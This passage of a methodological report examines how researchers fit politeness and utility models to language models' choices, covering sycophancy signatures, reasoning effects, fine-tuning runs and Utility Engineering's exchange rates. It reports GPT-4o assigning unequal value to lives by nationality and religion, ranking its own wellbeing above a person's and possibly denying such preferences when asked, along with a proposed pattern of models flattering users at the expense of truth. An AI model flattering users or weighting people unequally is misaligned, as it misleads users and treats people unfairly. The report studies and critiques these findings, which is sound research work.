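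$V(s)$ is how good the listener feels about a rating, which Yoon and colleagues set equal to the rating itself. They also subtract a small penalty for longer phrases, which this example leaves out. The speaker picks a phrase by the softmax rule with precision $\alpha$. With a precision of 4, a first speaker who cares only about information ($\phi = 1$) calls a one-star cake "terrible" 94% of the time, while one who cares only about kindness ($\phi = 0$) calls it "amazing" 99% of the time. At $\phi = 0.35$, the speaker's most common choice is "not amazing", at 51%.

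The pragmatic listener $L_1$ doesn't know what the speaker cares about, and so infers the rating and the speaker's $\phi$ together:

$$P_{L_1}(s, \phi \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s, \phi)\,P(s)\,P(\phi)$$

Yoon and colleagues allow any $\phi$ between 0 and 1. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the listener considers only 0, 0.35 and 1, all equally likely. After hearing "amazing", the literal listener gave a one-star cake a probability of 2%. The pragmatic listener gives it 20%, because a speaker who only wants to please would say "amazing" about any cake. After hearing "terrible", the pragmatic listener is 99% sure that the cake deserves one star.

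The second speaker $S_2$ scores each phrase by its effects on the pragmatic listener. The three utilities are

$$U_{\text{inf}}(u;s) = \ln P_{L_1}(s \mid u), \qquad U_{\text{soc}}(u) = \mathbb{E}_{L_1}[V(s) \mid u], \qquad U_{\text{pre}}(u;\phi) = \ln P_{L_1}(\phi \mid u)$$

and the speaker's choice follows from their weighted sum:

$$P_{S_2}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\omega_{\text{inf}} U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}} U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}} U_{\text{pre}}]\big)$$

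The three weights $\omega$ add up to one and set how much the second speaker cares about informing the listener, pleasing the listener and making an impression. In the presentational utility, $\phi$ is the trade-off that the second speaker wants the listener to see. A speaker with a high $\phi$ wants to look informative but may put little weight on actually informing the listener.

The next table gives scores for the three phrases for a one-star cake when the speaker wants to project $\phi = 0.35$. The fifth column shows the choices of a speaker who gives information and kindness a weight of 0.5 each and ignores the impression. The last column shows the choices when the weights are 0.2 on information, 0.2 on kindness and 0.6 on the impression.

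| Phrase | Informational | Social | Presentational | Chosen, two goals | Chosen, three goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | −0.01 | 1.01 | −1.32 | 52% | 23% |
| not amazing | −1.20 | 1.70 | −0.84 | 19% | 50% |
| amazing | −1.62 | 2.32 | −1.15 | 28% | 27% |

Without the third goal, "not amazing" is the least likely answer. Changing the balance between the other two goals never makes it the best one, because the best phrase switches straight from "terrible" to "amazing" once kindness has a weight above about 0.55. The third goal favors "not amazing" because the other phrases suggest a more one-sided speaker. Someone who says "terrible" probably cares only about information, and someone who says "amazing" probably just wants to please. The pragmatic listener therefore gives the projected mixture a probability of only 27% after "terrible" and 32% after "amazing", compared with 43% after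 "not amazing".

### What the model found in people

Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people recruited online. Each read 12 short scenarios in which someone asks a speaker for an opinion on, say, a poem, which the speaker privately rates at zero to three hearts. The scenarios covered every combination of the four ratings and three goals for the speaker: to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or both. Participants built the answer from "It was" or "It wasn't" and one of "terrible", "bad", "good" and "amazing", which gives eight possible phrases. A separate group of 51 people judged which phrases were true of which ratings.

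As predicted, people with both goals were the most indirect about bad work. For a poem worth zero hearts, they typically answered "not terrible" or "not bad". Both phrases are literally false of such a poem, unlike "not amazing" in the example above. Unlike the honesty score in the mushroom task, the informational utility measures only how likely the listener is to arrive at the right rating, so it doesn't penalize this falsehood directly.

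Yoon and colleagues also fitted versions of the model with one or more of the goals removed. The full version explained 97% of the variance in the answers, barely more than the 96% explained by the version without the social utility. They point out that many phrases are almost never chosen, which inflates these percentages. They therefore relied on Bayes factors, which penalize a model for being flexible enough to fit almost any data. The answers were at least 50,000 times more probable under the full model than under the next best, and only the full model produced the strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad".

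The fitted values for the full model are below.

| Goal given to participants | $\omega_{\text{inf}}$ | $\omega_{\text{soc}}$ | $\omega_{\text{pre}}$ | Projected $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The weight on information, $\omega_{\text{inf}}$, is 0.36 both for people who tried only to be informative and for people who also tried to be kind. The two groups differ in the weight on kindness and in the impression they wanted to give, so reading $\omega_{\text{inf}}$ alone as an honesty weight would miss the difference in their trade-offs.

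The values also depend on which goals the model includes. For people with both goals, removing the presentational utility raises the weight on information from 0.36 to 0.54, and removing the social utility lowers the projected $\phi$ from 0.36 to 0.17. A reader can therefore compare two agents' values of $\phi$ or $\omega$ only if they come from the same version of the model.

The same weights can imply different behavior when the list of phrases changes. In the three-phrase example, the human weights for the combined goal would make "terrible" the most likely answer at 51%, with "not amazing" at 36%.

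### Running the task on language models

Murthy and colleagues used this model for the cake experiment described at the start of the report. They kept the 13 scenario types and the eight phrases but replaced the hearts with one to five stars, which they considered more natural for language models trained on online reviews. An early version of their paper, *Inside you are many wolves* (2025), gives most of the details.

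The first step is to measure how the language model interprets each phrase, because the literal listener needs a value of $\theta$ for every phrase and rating. The researchers asked the model whether the speaker thought the cake was, for example, "not good", and required a yes or a no. They repeated this 52 times for each combination of phrase and rating, with different scenarios and names. The estimate is the number of yes answers plus one, divided by 54, so a phrase that the model never accepts still gets about 2% and the logarithms stay finite. Without this step, a language model that interprets "not good" in an unusual way could appear unusually kind.

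The second step is the choice of what to say, which the researchers framed in three ways. In the third person, the prompt asked what a named speaker would be most likely to say. In the first person, a user had tasted the cake and asked "What should I say?" In the second person, the language model had supposedly tasted the cake itself and was asked what it would say. The model therefore had to predict what a stranger would say, advise a user, or say what it would do itself. The main results average over all three framings, so a model that advises users to be franker than it would be itself would appear somewhere in the middle.

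The third step adds goals to the prompt, except in the default condition. In the other conditions, a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) describes an assistant that wants to be informative, to make someone feel good, or both, and the question repeats the goal.

The last step is the fit. Let $\Theta$ stand for the parameters $\phi$, $\alpha$ and the three weights, and let $M_{ij}$ be the number of times the language model picked phrase $i$ for rating $j$ (the researchers rescaled these counts first). Bayesian fitting starts by treating all parameter values as equally plausible and then favors those that make the observed choices more probable:

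$$P(\Theta \mid M) \propto P(\Theta) \prod_{i,j} P_{S_2}(u_i \mid s_j; \Theta)^{M_{ij}}$$

No simple formula gives the answer, so the researchers used Stan, a program that draws parameter values in proportion to this probability. They ran four chains, discarded the first 2,000 draws of each as warm-up, and kept the next 2,000. The average of the kept draws is the estimate, and their spread gives a 95% interval.

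For the commercial models, the researchers compared the fitted politeness model's predictions with those of the same model using randomly drawn parameters. The mean squared error on held-out answers was 0.03 with the fitted parameters and 0.06 with the random ones, which correspond to typical errors of about 17 and 24 percentage points in the probability of a single phrase. The fitted parameters clearly predict better, but random parameters are a weak baseline, and beating them doesn't show that the model needs three goals. Comparing several versions of the model with each other, as Yoon and colleagues did, can test that.

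### What precision means in this model

In the early version of the paper, the average precision was 3.55 for Anthropic's models, 4.84 for OpenAI's and 6.18 for Google's. Utilities influence choices at any precision above 0, and how strongly they do so depends on their scale. A precision of 1 therefore has no special status, though Murthy and colleagues treat averages above 1 as a sign that the three utilities influence the choices.

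Precision is also harder to separate from the weights here than in the two-value model. Yoon and colleagues use the same $\alpha$ for both speakers, and Murthy and colleagues follow them. In the two-value model, a lower sampling temperature raises only the fitted precision, but here a higher $\alpha$ also makes the imagined first speaker more consistent. The pragmatic listener then draws firmer conclusions from each phrase, all three utilities change, and the fitted weights may shift to compensate. Two language models with the same underlying preferences could therefore receive different weights if they were sampled at different temperatures.

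Comparisons with people also require care. Because $V(s)$ is the rating itself, the social utility spans four points on the five-star scale used for language models and three on the heart scale used for people. The same social weight therefore has more influence in the fits to language models than in those to people.

### Does reasoning make models more informative?

The projected $\phi$ was higher with reasoning, by 0.228 at low effort and 0.211 at medium effort. This is the increase described at the start of the report. (The early version gave 0.21 and 0.19.) For comparison, telling people to be informative instead of kind raised their $\phi$ by 0.12, from 0.37 to 0.49.

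The weights $\omega$ changed less consistently. According to the early version, Anthropic's reasoning model put more weight on information and less on kindness than the model without reasoning. OpenAI's also put more weight on information, but the difference in kindness wasn't statistically significant. Google's models showed no significant difference in any of the three weights. Their shift in $\phi$ would then mean that the reasoning model gave more priority to appearing informative but no more to being informative, which seems a strange conclusion to draw from answers to a multiple-choice question.

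The change of models noted earlier for OpenAI affects all three companies, as a table in the paper's appendix shows.

| Company | No reasoning | Low and medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash preview (April 2025) |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-4o | o4-mini (April 2025) |

Anthropic's and Google's models in the last column are newer than the ones in the same row they are compared with, and OpenAI's belongs to a different product line. Any change in training data, size or feedback could therefore have produced the increase in $\phi$. Only the comparison between low and medium effort varies reasoning within one model, and it showed no significant difference ($p = 0.57$). The results are equally compatible with reasoning having no effect and with a threshold effect, in which a little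 reasoning matters and more adds nothing.

Differences between models without reasoning can be large. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, ran the original experiment on 11 language models and added a condition with no stated goal. In that condition, GPT-4o answered almost the same way as when it was told to be informative (rank correlation 0.99). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that correlation was only 0.49, and its answers with no stated goal were closer to those it gave when told to be both informative and kind (0.73). Both models answered without a reasoning mode, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gentler answers may be a trait of that model.

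A cleaner experiment would compare one model with its reasoning switched on and off, which hybrid models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet allow. All the models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released several newer generations, so applying the result to today's assistants would also require testing current models.

### Goal prompts and a possible sign of sycophancy

Stated goals changed the fitted values in the expected directions. Murthy and Qian report that the shifts were similar across the three companies' models but larger than in people.

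People and language models were given different instructions, though. Yoon and colleagues asked people what Ann would say if she wanted to make Bob feel good "but not necessarily give informative feedback", which left them free to be informative as well. The prompt for the language models described an assistant that wants to make someone feel good "rather than give informative feedback", and repeated this in the question. That presents informative feedback as something to avoid, so a language model that stopped being informative was arguably following its instructions more closely than one that kept a balance. Some of the difference between people and language models could come from this wording.

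The kind-goal condition also produced the pattern that the researchers had proposed as a signature of sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of the truth. The signature has four parts:

- a low projected $\phi$, so the speaker wants to look kind
- a high weight on the impression
- a low weight on information
- a low weight on actually making the listener feel good

People with the same goal didn't show this pattern, since their weights were 0.25 on information and 0.31 on kindness. Models from all three companies did, and the sharpest change came between no reasoning and low reasoning. That step again changes the model as well as the amount of reasoning.

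The signature is appealing because it separates a flatterer, who cares about seeming nice, from a kind person, who cares about the listener's feelings. But nobody has yet shown that it identifies sycophantic models. The pattern appeared when the prompt asked for flattery, but the early version of the paper reports no strong examples of it in the default condition. The paper suggests testing the signature on models that are known to be sycophantic or have been deliberately trained to be. If it appeared in those models without a prompt for flattery, and stayed absent in ordinary ones, it would be much more convincing as a sign of sycophancy.

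The two motives are also hard to tell apart from the answers alone. Neither the social utility nor the presentational utility depends on how good the cake really is. In the three-phrase example, a second speaker who only wants the listener to feel good calls any cake "amazing" 92% of the time. One who only wants to look kind ($\phi = 0$) says it practically always. Doubling the precision to 8 raises the 92% to over 99%, which makes the two speakers almost impossible to distinguish. Using eight phrases can help, because the two motives may rank phrases such as "good" and "not bad" differently, but only if the language model sometimes uses these phrases.

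Zhao and Hawkins found that language models usually picked a single phrase for a given scenario, rating and goal, even at a sampling temperature of 1 and with varied descriptions of the speaker, whereas people spread their answers over several phrases. According to Yoon and colleagues, a speaker who wants to appear kind is over-the-top positive. A fit to near-unanimous flattery might therefore attribute it to the presentational goal because that goal produces more extreme answers. The resulting low weight on kindness would be weak evidence about whether the language model is a sincere or an insincere flatterer.

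Murthy and colleagues acknowledge a general version of this problem. They write that it could be hard to draw robust conclusions about the parameters of a model as complex as the second speaker, and that sampling methods such as Stan's don't always give stable and unbiased estimates when computing power is limited.

### Eight training runs

In a second study, Murthy and colleagues tracked the fitted values while training small open models. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, and paired each with two feedback datasets. UltraFeedback is synthetic and covers a wide range of instructions, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF consists of human judgements and emphasizes helpfulness and harmlessness.

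Each of these four combinations was trained separately with two methods, for a total of eight runs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the model writes new answers, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Before either method, every model was trained to imitate the better answers for one pass through the data.

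All the fitted values changed most in the first quarter of the preference training. Qwen ended with a higher weight on information than Llama and a lower weight on the impression, with every dataset and method. UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information than HH-RLHF, which led to a higher weight on kindness, especially with PPO. The training method made little difference except to $\phi$. PPO brought $\phi$ to about 0.7 for all four combinations of model and dataset, while DPO brought it almost to 1 for Qwen and left Llama more balanced.

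These differences match the content of the datasets, which is some evidence that the method measures what it should. If the fitted weights were just noise, the weight on kindness would be unlikely to increase after training on feedback about harmlessness.

Murthy and colleagues conclude more broadly that the choice of starting model, including its pretraining data, may matter more than the feedback or the method. They cite work by Christian and colleagues (2026) on reward models inheriting values from pretraining. The eight runs are modest evidence for this conclusion, because the two starting models differ in many ways besides their pretraining data, and both had already received instruction training from their makers. The feedback datasets and methods may also have been too similar to produce large effects. As the researchers point out, each run made only one pass through the feedback,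 and the reward model for PPO had been trained on parts of both datasets.

A more serious doubt is whether Llama can do the task. Zhao and Hawkins included the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct among their 11 models. Its answers had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with people's answers, compared with 0.73 for the 70-billion-parameter version, and they report that models of this size often failed the multiple-choice task altogether. The prompts differed, and Murthy and colleagues trained the model further, so their versions may have done better. But if Llama often picked phrases without much regard to the rating, its lower weight on information could reflect an inability to do the task, since Stan would still return a full set of weights for such answers. The comparison with random parameters doesn't settle the question, because it used only the commercial models.

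### When the speaker can say anything

The politeness model needs a fixed list of phrases, which both research teams regard as a limitation. Yoon and colleagues note that real speakers can choose from a potentially infinite set of things to say. Murthy and colleagues write that such models are usually built for one task and don't easily extend to open-ended language.

Zhao and Hawkins used the same scenarios but removed the list of phrases, so that people and language models answered in their own words. For each scenario, they collected three answers from people and three from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Of the 1,248 answers, 527 judged the work with an adjective, as the eight phrases do, and only 35 of these, under 3% of all answers, used polite negation. Polite negation, which the 2020 model explains so well, is therefore rare when people and language models can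 answer freely, though it did occur most often for bad work, as the model predicts.

Other strategies took its place. Zhao and Hawkins give an example in *Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models* in which the speaker rates a friend's poem at zero hearts and wants to be both kind and informative. A human participant called the poet talented and said that more effort would make the poem superb. A language model praised the effort and potential, then said that the rhythm and flow needed improvement. Both answers combine praise with criticism, which none of the eight phrases can do, and neither reveals that the speaker thought the poem deserved zero hearts.

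Another group of people preferred the language models' answers to the human ones in 66% of comparisons, most strongly when the speaker's goal was to be informative. Zhao and Hawkins couldn't explain this preference by word choice or politeness strategies. They suspect that some evaluators ignored the stated rating and goal and picked whichever answer sounded nicer. If so, the 66% is weak evidence of how well the answers balanced the two goals.

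The language models also hedged more than people did, especially about good work. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson classify hedging and indirectness as negative politeness, which avoids imposing on the listener. People used less of it as the ratings rose, but the language models kept using it. Such hedged praise might lead a listener to think the work was worse than the speaker believed.

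This habit could also mislead a fit. An assistant may hedge to spare someone's feelings, or because its training made cautious wording a habit in every context. A researcher can separate the two by including five-star work, where there is nothing to soften. If the assistant still hedges, a weight on kindness doesn't explain it. To fit a politeness model to such free answers, someone would have to score each one for how much it reveals about the rating, how it makes the listener feel and what it suggests about the speaker. Murthy and colleagues suggest that language models could do this scoring, but every fitted weight would then depend on a second language model's scores.

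## Estimating utilities and exchange rates from pairwise comparisons

The mushroom and politeness models can only estimate weights for the values that researchers built into them. If a language model's choices also depended on the nationality of the people it helps, neither fit would show it. Another approach starts without a list of values. The researcher writes down many possible outcomes, repeatedly asks the language model to choose between two of them, and fits a separate utility to each outcome.

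*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to 23 language models and 500 outcomes. Some outcomes concern the model itself (it receives a kayak, or becomes a fry cook at McDonald's), and others concern the world (global poverty falls by 10%, or an asteroid devastates the Earth). The most disputed result is an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life, computed from the utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers.

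### Thurstonian and Bradley-Terry models

The method treats the fluctuating responses in Thurstone's model as utilities. Each outcome $o$ has a utility that follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu(o)$ and variance $\sigma^2(o)$:

$$U(o) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(o), \sigma^2(o)\big)$$

If the utilities of $x$ and $y$ vary independently, the choice between them depends on the gap between their means, divided by the standard deviation of the difference:

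$$z = \frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}$$

The agent prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the utilities of $x$ and $y$ have means of 1 and 0 and a variance of 0.5 each, $z$ is 1 and the agent prefers $x$ 84% of the time.

The main alternative is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the softmax choice rule for two options with the precision set to 1:

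$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mu(x)-\mu(y))}}$$

The Bradley-Terry and Thurstonian models are both random utility models (*Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, 2026). If all outcomes have the same variance, the two models make nearly the same predictions. For example, if an agent prefers $x$ to $y$ 73% of the time and $y$ to $z$ 73% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that it prefers $x$ to $z$ 88% of the time, and the Thurstonian model predicts 89%.

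The two models differ more when some outcomes are vaguer than others. Owning "a popular domain name", one of the 500 outcomes, could be worth a fortune or very little. Suppose the domain name has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, while a clearly good and a clearly bad outcome have means of 1 and −1 and variances of 0.1. The agent then prefers the good outcome to the domain name 75% of the time and the domain name to the bad outcome 75% of the time, but it almost always prefers the good outcome to the bad one. Bradley-Terry can't represent this pattern, because under that model the two 75% rates imply a rate of about 90% for the third comparison.

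This flexibility doubles the number of parameters. The zero and unit of the scale are still arbitrary, because adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number, does not change any prediction.

### Choosing pairs and handling order flips

Mazeika and colleagues describe the two options as "observations about the state of the world", ask the model which implied state it would prefer, and require a reply of only "A" or "B". They usually run each prompt ten times at temperature 1.

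With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, too many to test repeatedly on 23 models, so the researchers choose pairs adaptively. They start with random pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fit a first set of utilities. Then they query some of the untested pairs whose fitted means are close together and whose outcomes have had few comparisons, refit, and repeat. Close pairs are informative for the same reason as the hard choices in the mushroom task. This procedure predicts preferences more accurately than random sampling with the same number of queries.

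A drawback of testing only some pairs is that two outcomes may never be compared directly. Their order then depends on how each compared with other outcomes, and critics who reran the released code found fits that ranked receiving $600,000 above receiving $800,000. The researchers attributed such swaps to noise and said they mostly disappear when every pair is tested. A critic suggested constraining the fit so that larger sums have higher utilities, which seems sensible once a pilot has confirmed that the model prefers more money.

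The order of the options caused a bigger problem. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always took the money when the amount was raised to $10,000 and always took the car when it was lowered to $1,000. The paper concludes that GPT-4o answers "A" when it is indifferent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favors "B" in such cases. Averaging over both orders turns a constant "A" into a 50% preference for each option. Utilities fitted to the averaged answers predicted held-out comparisons much better for many models.

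Averaging over the two orders can make a real preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a language model would choose $x$ 73% of the time (a log odds of 1) if position had no effect, but the option listed first, labeled "A", gets 3 added to its log odds. The model then picks $x$ 98% of the time when $x$ comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, so the fit makes the model look nearly indifferent. A researcher can avoid this by adding a position term to the choice model, which would recover the 73%.

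### Coherence and scale

Mazeika and colleagues measure how coherent a model's answers are in three ways. They measure completeness, meaning that the model has a preference between any two outcomes, by its average confidence across comparisons. To measure transitivity, they draw random sets of three outcomes and calculate the probability of a cycle, in which the model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. They also test how accurately the fitted utilities predict held-out choices.

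All three improve with scale, for which the paper mostly uses a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, as a proxy. Larger models are more confident and easier to predict, and their probability of a cycle drops below 1%, compared with 25% if choices were made by coin flip. Larger models also have more similar utilities, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training data. They conclude that language models develop value systems as the models grow.

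Newer models are coherent in the same sense. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in four domains. Three domains covered saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species, and the fourth covered political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and 88.9% in the worst case.

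Coherence is a weak requirement, though. A model that always preferred the longer description would never produce a cycle, and a utility model fitted to its choices would predict them almost perfectly. The 500 outcomes also range from a kayak to an asteroid impact, so many comparisons are easy for any agent that understands them. These measures rule out random answering, but they are much weaker evidence that the model has values in any richer sense.

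### Working out an exchange rate

To compare goods, the researchers write outcomes that combine a good with a quantity, such as $N$ lives saved in one country. They first fit a free utility to each outcome and then draw a logarithmic curve through the utilities for each good:

$$U(N) = a + b \ln N$$

(The paper swaps the letters $a$ and $b$.) Under this curve, every doubling of the number saved adds the same amount of utility. If two groups have the same slope $b$ and intercepts $a_1$ and $a_2$, one life in the first group has the same utility as $N$ lives in the second when $a_1 = a_2 + b \ln N$, which gives

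$$N = e^{(a_1-a_2)/b}$$

The table shows the exchange rate when the intercepts differ by 1. Each outcome has a variance of 0.5, so in every row the agent prefers one life in the first group to one in the second 84% of the time.

| Slope $b$ | Prefers saving 10 people to 1, same group | Lives in the second group equal to one in the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 72% | 55 |
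| 0.1 | 59% | about 22,000 |

The exchange rate depends on the slope as much as on the preference between the groups. If an agent's choices barely depend on how many people are saved, even a modest preference for one group produces a very large rate, because it takes many extra lives in the other group to offset it. At a slope of 0.1, a 55% preference for one group becomes a rate of 3.5 to 1.

The ten-to-one rate for GPT-4o therefore means only that saving an American instead of a Japanese person lowers the fitted utility as much as saving one person instead of ten. This could reflect a strong preference between nationalities or a weak response to the number of people saved. Checking how often the model prefers saving ten people to saving one within the same country can distinguish the two.

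The estimated exchange rate also depends on the shape of the curve drawn between measured utilities. Suppose a researcher has measured the second group only at 1 and 100 lives, with utilities of 0 and 2.3, and one life in the first group has a utility of 1. With the same choices, that life is worth 7.4 lives in the second group if the curve is logarithmic and 44 if it is a straight line.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the curve fits GPT-4o's utilities very closely, and they drop any good whose mean squared error exceeds 0.05. At that limit, the typical error is about 0.22 units of utility, which at a slope of 0.5 corresponds to a factor of 1.6 in the number of lives. An error of that size could easily produce an exchange rate of 1.5 to 1, but it couldn't produce a rate of 10 to 1 by itself.

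If the slopes differ between groups, the exchange rate depends on the number of lives being compared. With slopes of 1 and 0.5 and the same intercept difference of 1, one life in the first group is worth 7.4 in the second, but ten lives in the first are worth about 740. The paper hides this dependence by combining comparisons in both directions into one reciprocal rate for each pair of goods.

The published rates for GPT-4o include the following:

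- Roughly ten American lives equal one Japanese life, and American lives rank below Chinese lives, which rank below Pakistani ones.
- Roughly ten Christian lives equal one atheist life.
- GPT-4o's own wellbeing counts for more than that of a middle-class American, measured in years of life adjusted for quality.

The researchers add that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly. They see this as a reason to fit utilities to many of the model's choices instead of asking it.

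### Objections to the wording and the forced choice

The question can be read as asking which piece of news is better, not which people to save. If someone learned that 100 people in Iceland had been saved from famine, they would also learn that Iceland had a famine, so the news would be partly bad. They could therefore prefer the same news from a poorer country without valuing Icelandic lives less. The researchers replied that they had meant to compare news against a baseline, and that their outcomes mention terminal illness, which exists everywhere and so adds little information.

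That answers the famine problem fairly well, but the prompt also doesn't state that the people in the other option will die. One critic reran the experiment on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with each option stating who would be saved and who would die. The gaps between nationalities and between religions became much smaller. The researchers objected that the new wording describes different states of the world, so it needn't produce the same utilities. They also reported that exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering. The ten-to-one rate is therefore best read as a summary of answers given to one wording without reasoning first, and is poor evidence about what GPT-4o would recommend to a hospital or an aid agency.

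Critics also questioned the forced choice. A person asked whether they would rather save Christians or Muslims might reject the question, and if they had to pick a letter, their choice would be weak evidence of what they would do in a real emergency. The researchers replied that random utility models handle this correctly, because an agent without a preference will pick each option about 50% of the time, averaged over both orders of the options.

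The reply works for indifference, but an agent can also regard two outcomes as impossible to rank. Slightly improving one outcome can distinguish the two cases. An agent that is indifferent between $3,000 and a car should prefer $3,100 to the car, while one that can't rank them may remain undecided. GPT-4o's answers became consistent at $1,000 and $10,000, but changing the sum by a factor of three or more is too coarse to tell the cases apart. Using smaller steps would take little effort and make this a useful test.

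### Exchange rates in a news article or a vlog

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they estimated change when the prompt uses a different language, spelling, phrasing or set of option labels, or includes unrelated software logs. The correlations between versions were high. However, a correlation across a whole list of outcomes can stay high even when outcomes with similar utilities change order, because a few extreme outcomes account for much of the variation.

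Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found this pattern when they changed the task in which a choice appears. They asked five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or with no task at all. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. The researchers tested all 1,225 pairs 20 times in each context, half in each order, which gave 122,500 choices per model.

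The broad ranking hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The order within categories such as human life was much less stable. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. This was true for two regions when the task was a vlog script and for none in the other contexts.

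The study also reports that exchange rates shifted by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes. This number needs careful interpretation because Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate as the ratio of two fitted utilities, with "no change" set to zero. The ratio gives the number of units of one good that equal another only if utility grows in proportion to quantity, and the logarithmic curves in the 2025 paper suggest that it doesn't. A small shift in a utility close to zero can also change the ratio a lot. If an outcome's utility moves from 0.1 to 0.3, every ratio with that utility in the denominator falls to a third of its earlier value.

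The factor of 2.47 is also the ratio of the largest of five estimates to the smallest, so sampling noise alone would push it above 1. The average shift across all pairs of contexts was a factor of 1.55. The changes in rank are better evidence, because the researchers tested them for significance and they don't depend on where zero lies.

Pooling answers from several contexts may not solve the problem. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* points out that an average of several Thurstonian models need not be a Thurstonian model. A researcher who wants one number per outcome should therefore fit each context separately first and check that the utilities agree.

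### Preferred outcomes as rewards

Mazeika and colleagues tried to test whether a model's ranking of outcomes guides what it does or matters only when someone asks for a comparison. They asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This extends the result beyond choices between two lettered options, but the models were still only stating preferences about hypothetical situations.

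Zhou and Ackerman used the outcomes as rewards instead. They had seven models write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and translate Chinese texts. They told the models that each text was for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. In one version of each prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which of the two texts was better without seeing the rewards.

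| What differed between the two prompts | Texts judged better |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% for the high-ranked outcome |
| Urging the model to do its best against no urging | 76.8% for the urged version |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% for "world-class" |
| Harmful cause against no stated cause | 40.5% for the harmful cause |

The preferred outcomes had no detectable effect, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse texts and that the judges could tell the difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices don't show that a preference has any incentive value for the model.

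That conclusion holds for this kind of incentive, but the contrast between rewards was mild. In three of the four domains both outcomes were lives saved, so even the low-ranked reward was a good cause. An assistant with strong preferences might also do its best on every task because its training rewarded good work, yet still favor some groups when dividing resources. A direct test of the ten-to-one rate would ask the model to divide resources between groups in a realistic setting and vary only their nationalities.

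### Utilities in activations and an attempt to change them

Fitted utilities summarize models' answers, so Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They recorded the activations while a model processed a single outcome, and trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the outcome's Thurstonian mean and variance. They then used the predicted means and variances to predict the model's choices between two outcomes.

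The probes became more accurate with scale, and in larger models they approached the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the choices. Deeper layers also gave better predictions than early ones. So the information needed to rank the outcomes is present before the model has seen the alternative, although a probe can't show that the model uses it to choose.

The researchers also tried to replace one model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. They had Llama-3.3-70B play six citizens per question, with profiles taken from US census data. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer "A" or "B" in the same proportions as the simulated citizens, while a second term in the training objective kept its activations on ordinary text close to the original ones. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

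The training clearly changed the answers, but the test was fairly easy. The 12,746 questions covered only 373 outcomes and were split between training and testing, so most outcomes in the test questions had probably appeared in training, in other pairs. The test questions also had the same format as the training questions. On open-ended questions, the model named its highest-utility outcome 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% after. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model still uses its utilities, but at these rates they predict its open-ended answers rather poorly both before and after training.

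### An application to education

The method can also describe a model's preferences in a single field. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) developed 48 principles for AI in teaching with a panel of up to 23 experts, and wrote three scenarios for each principle, one that follows it, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. GPT-5.1 then compared all 10,296 pairs of scenarios in German, ten times each.

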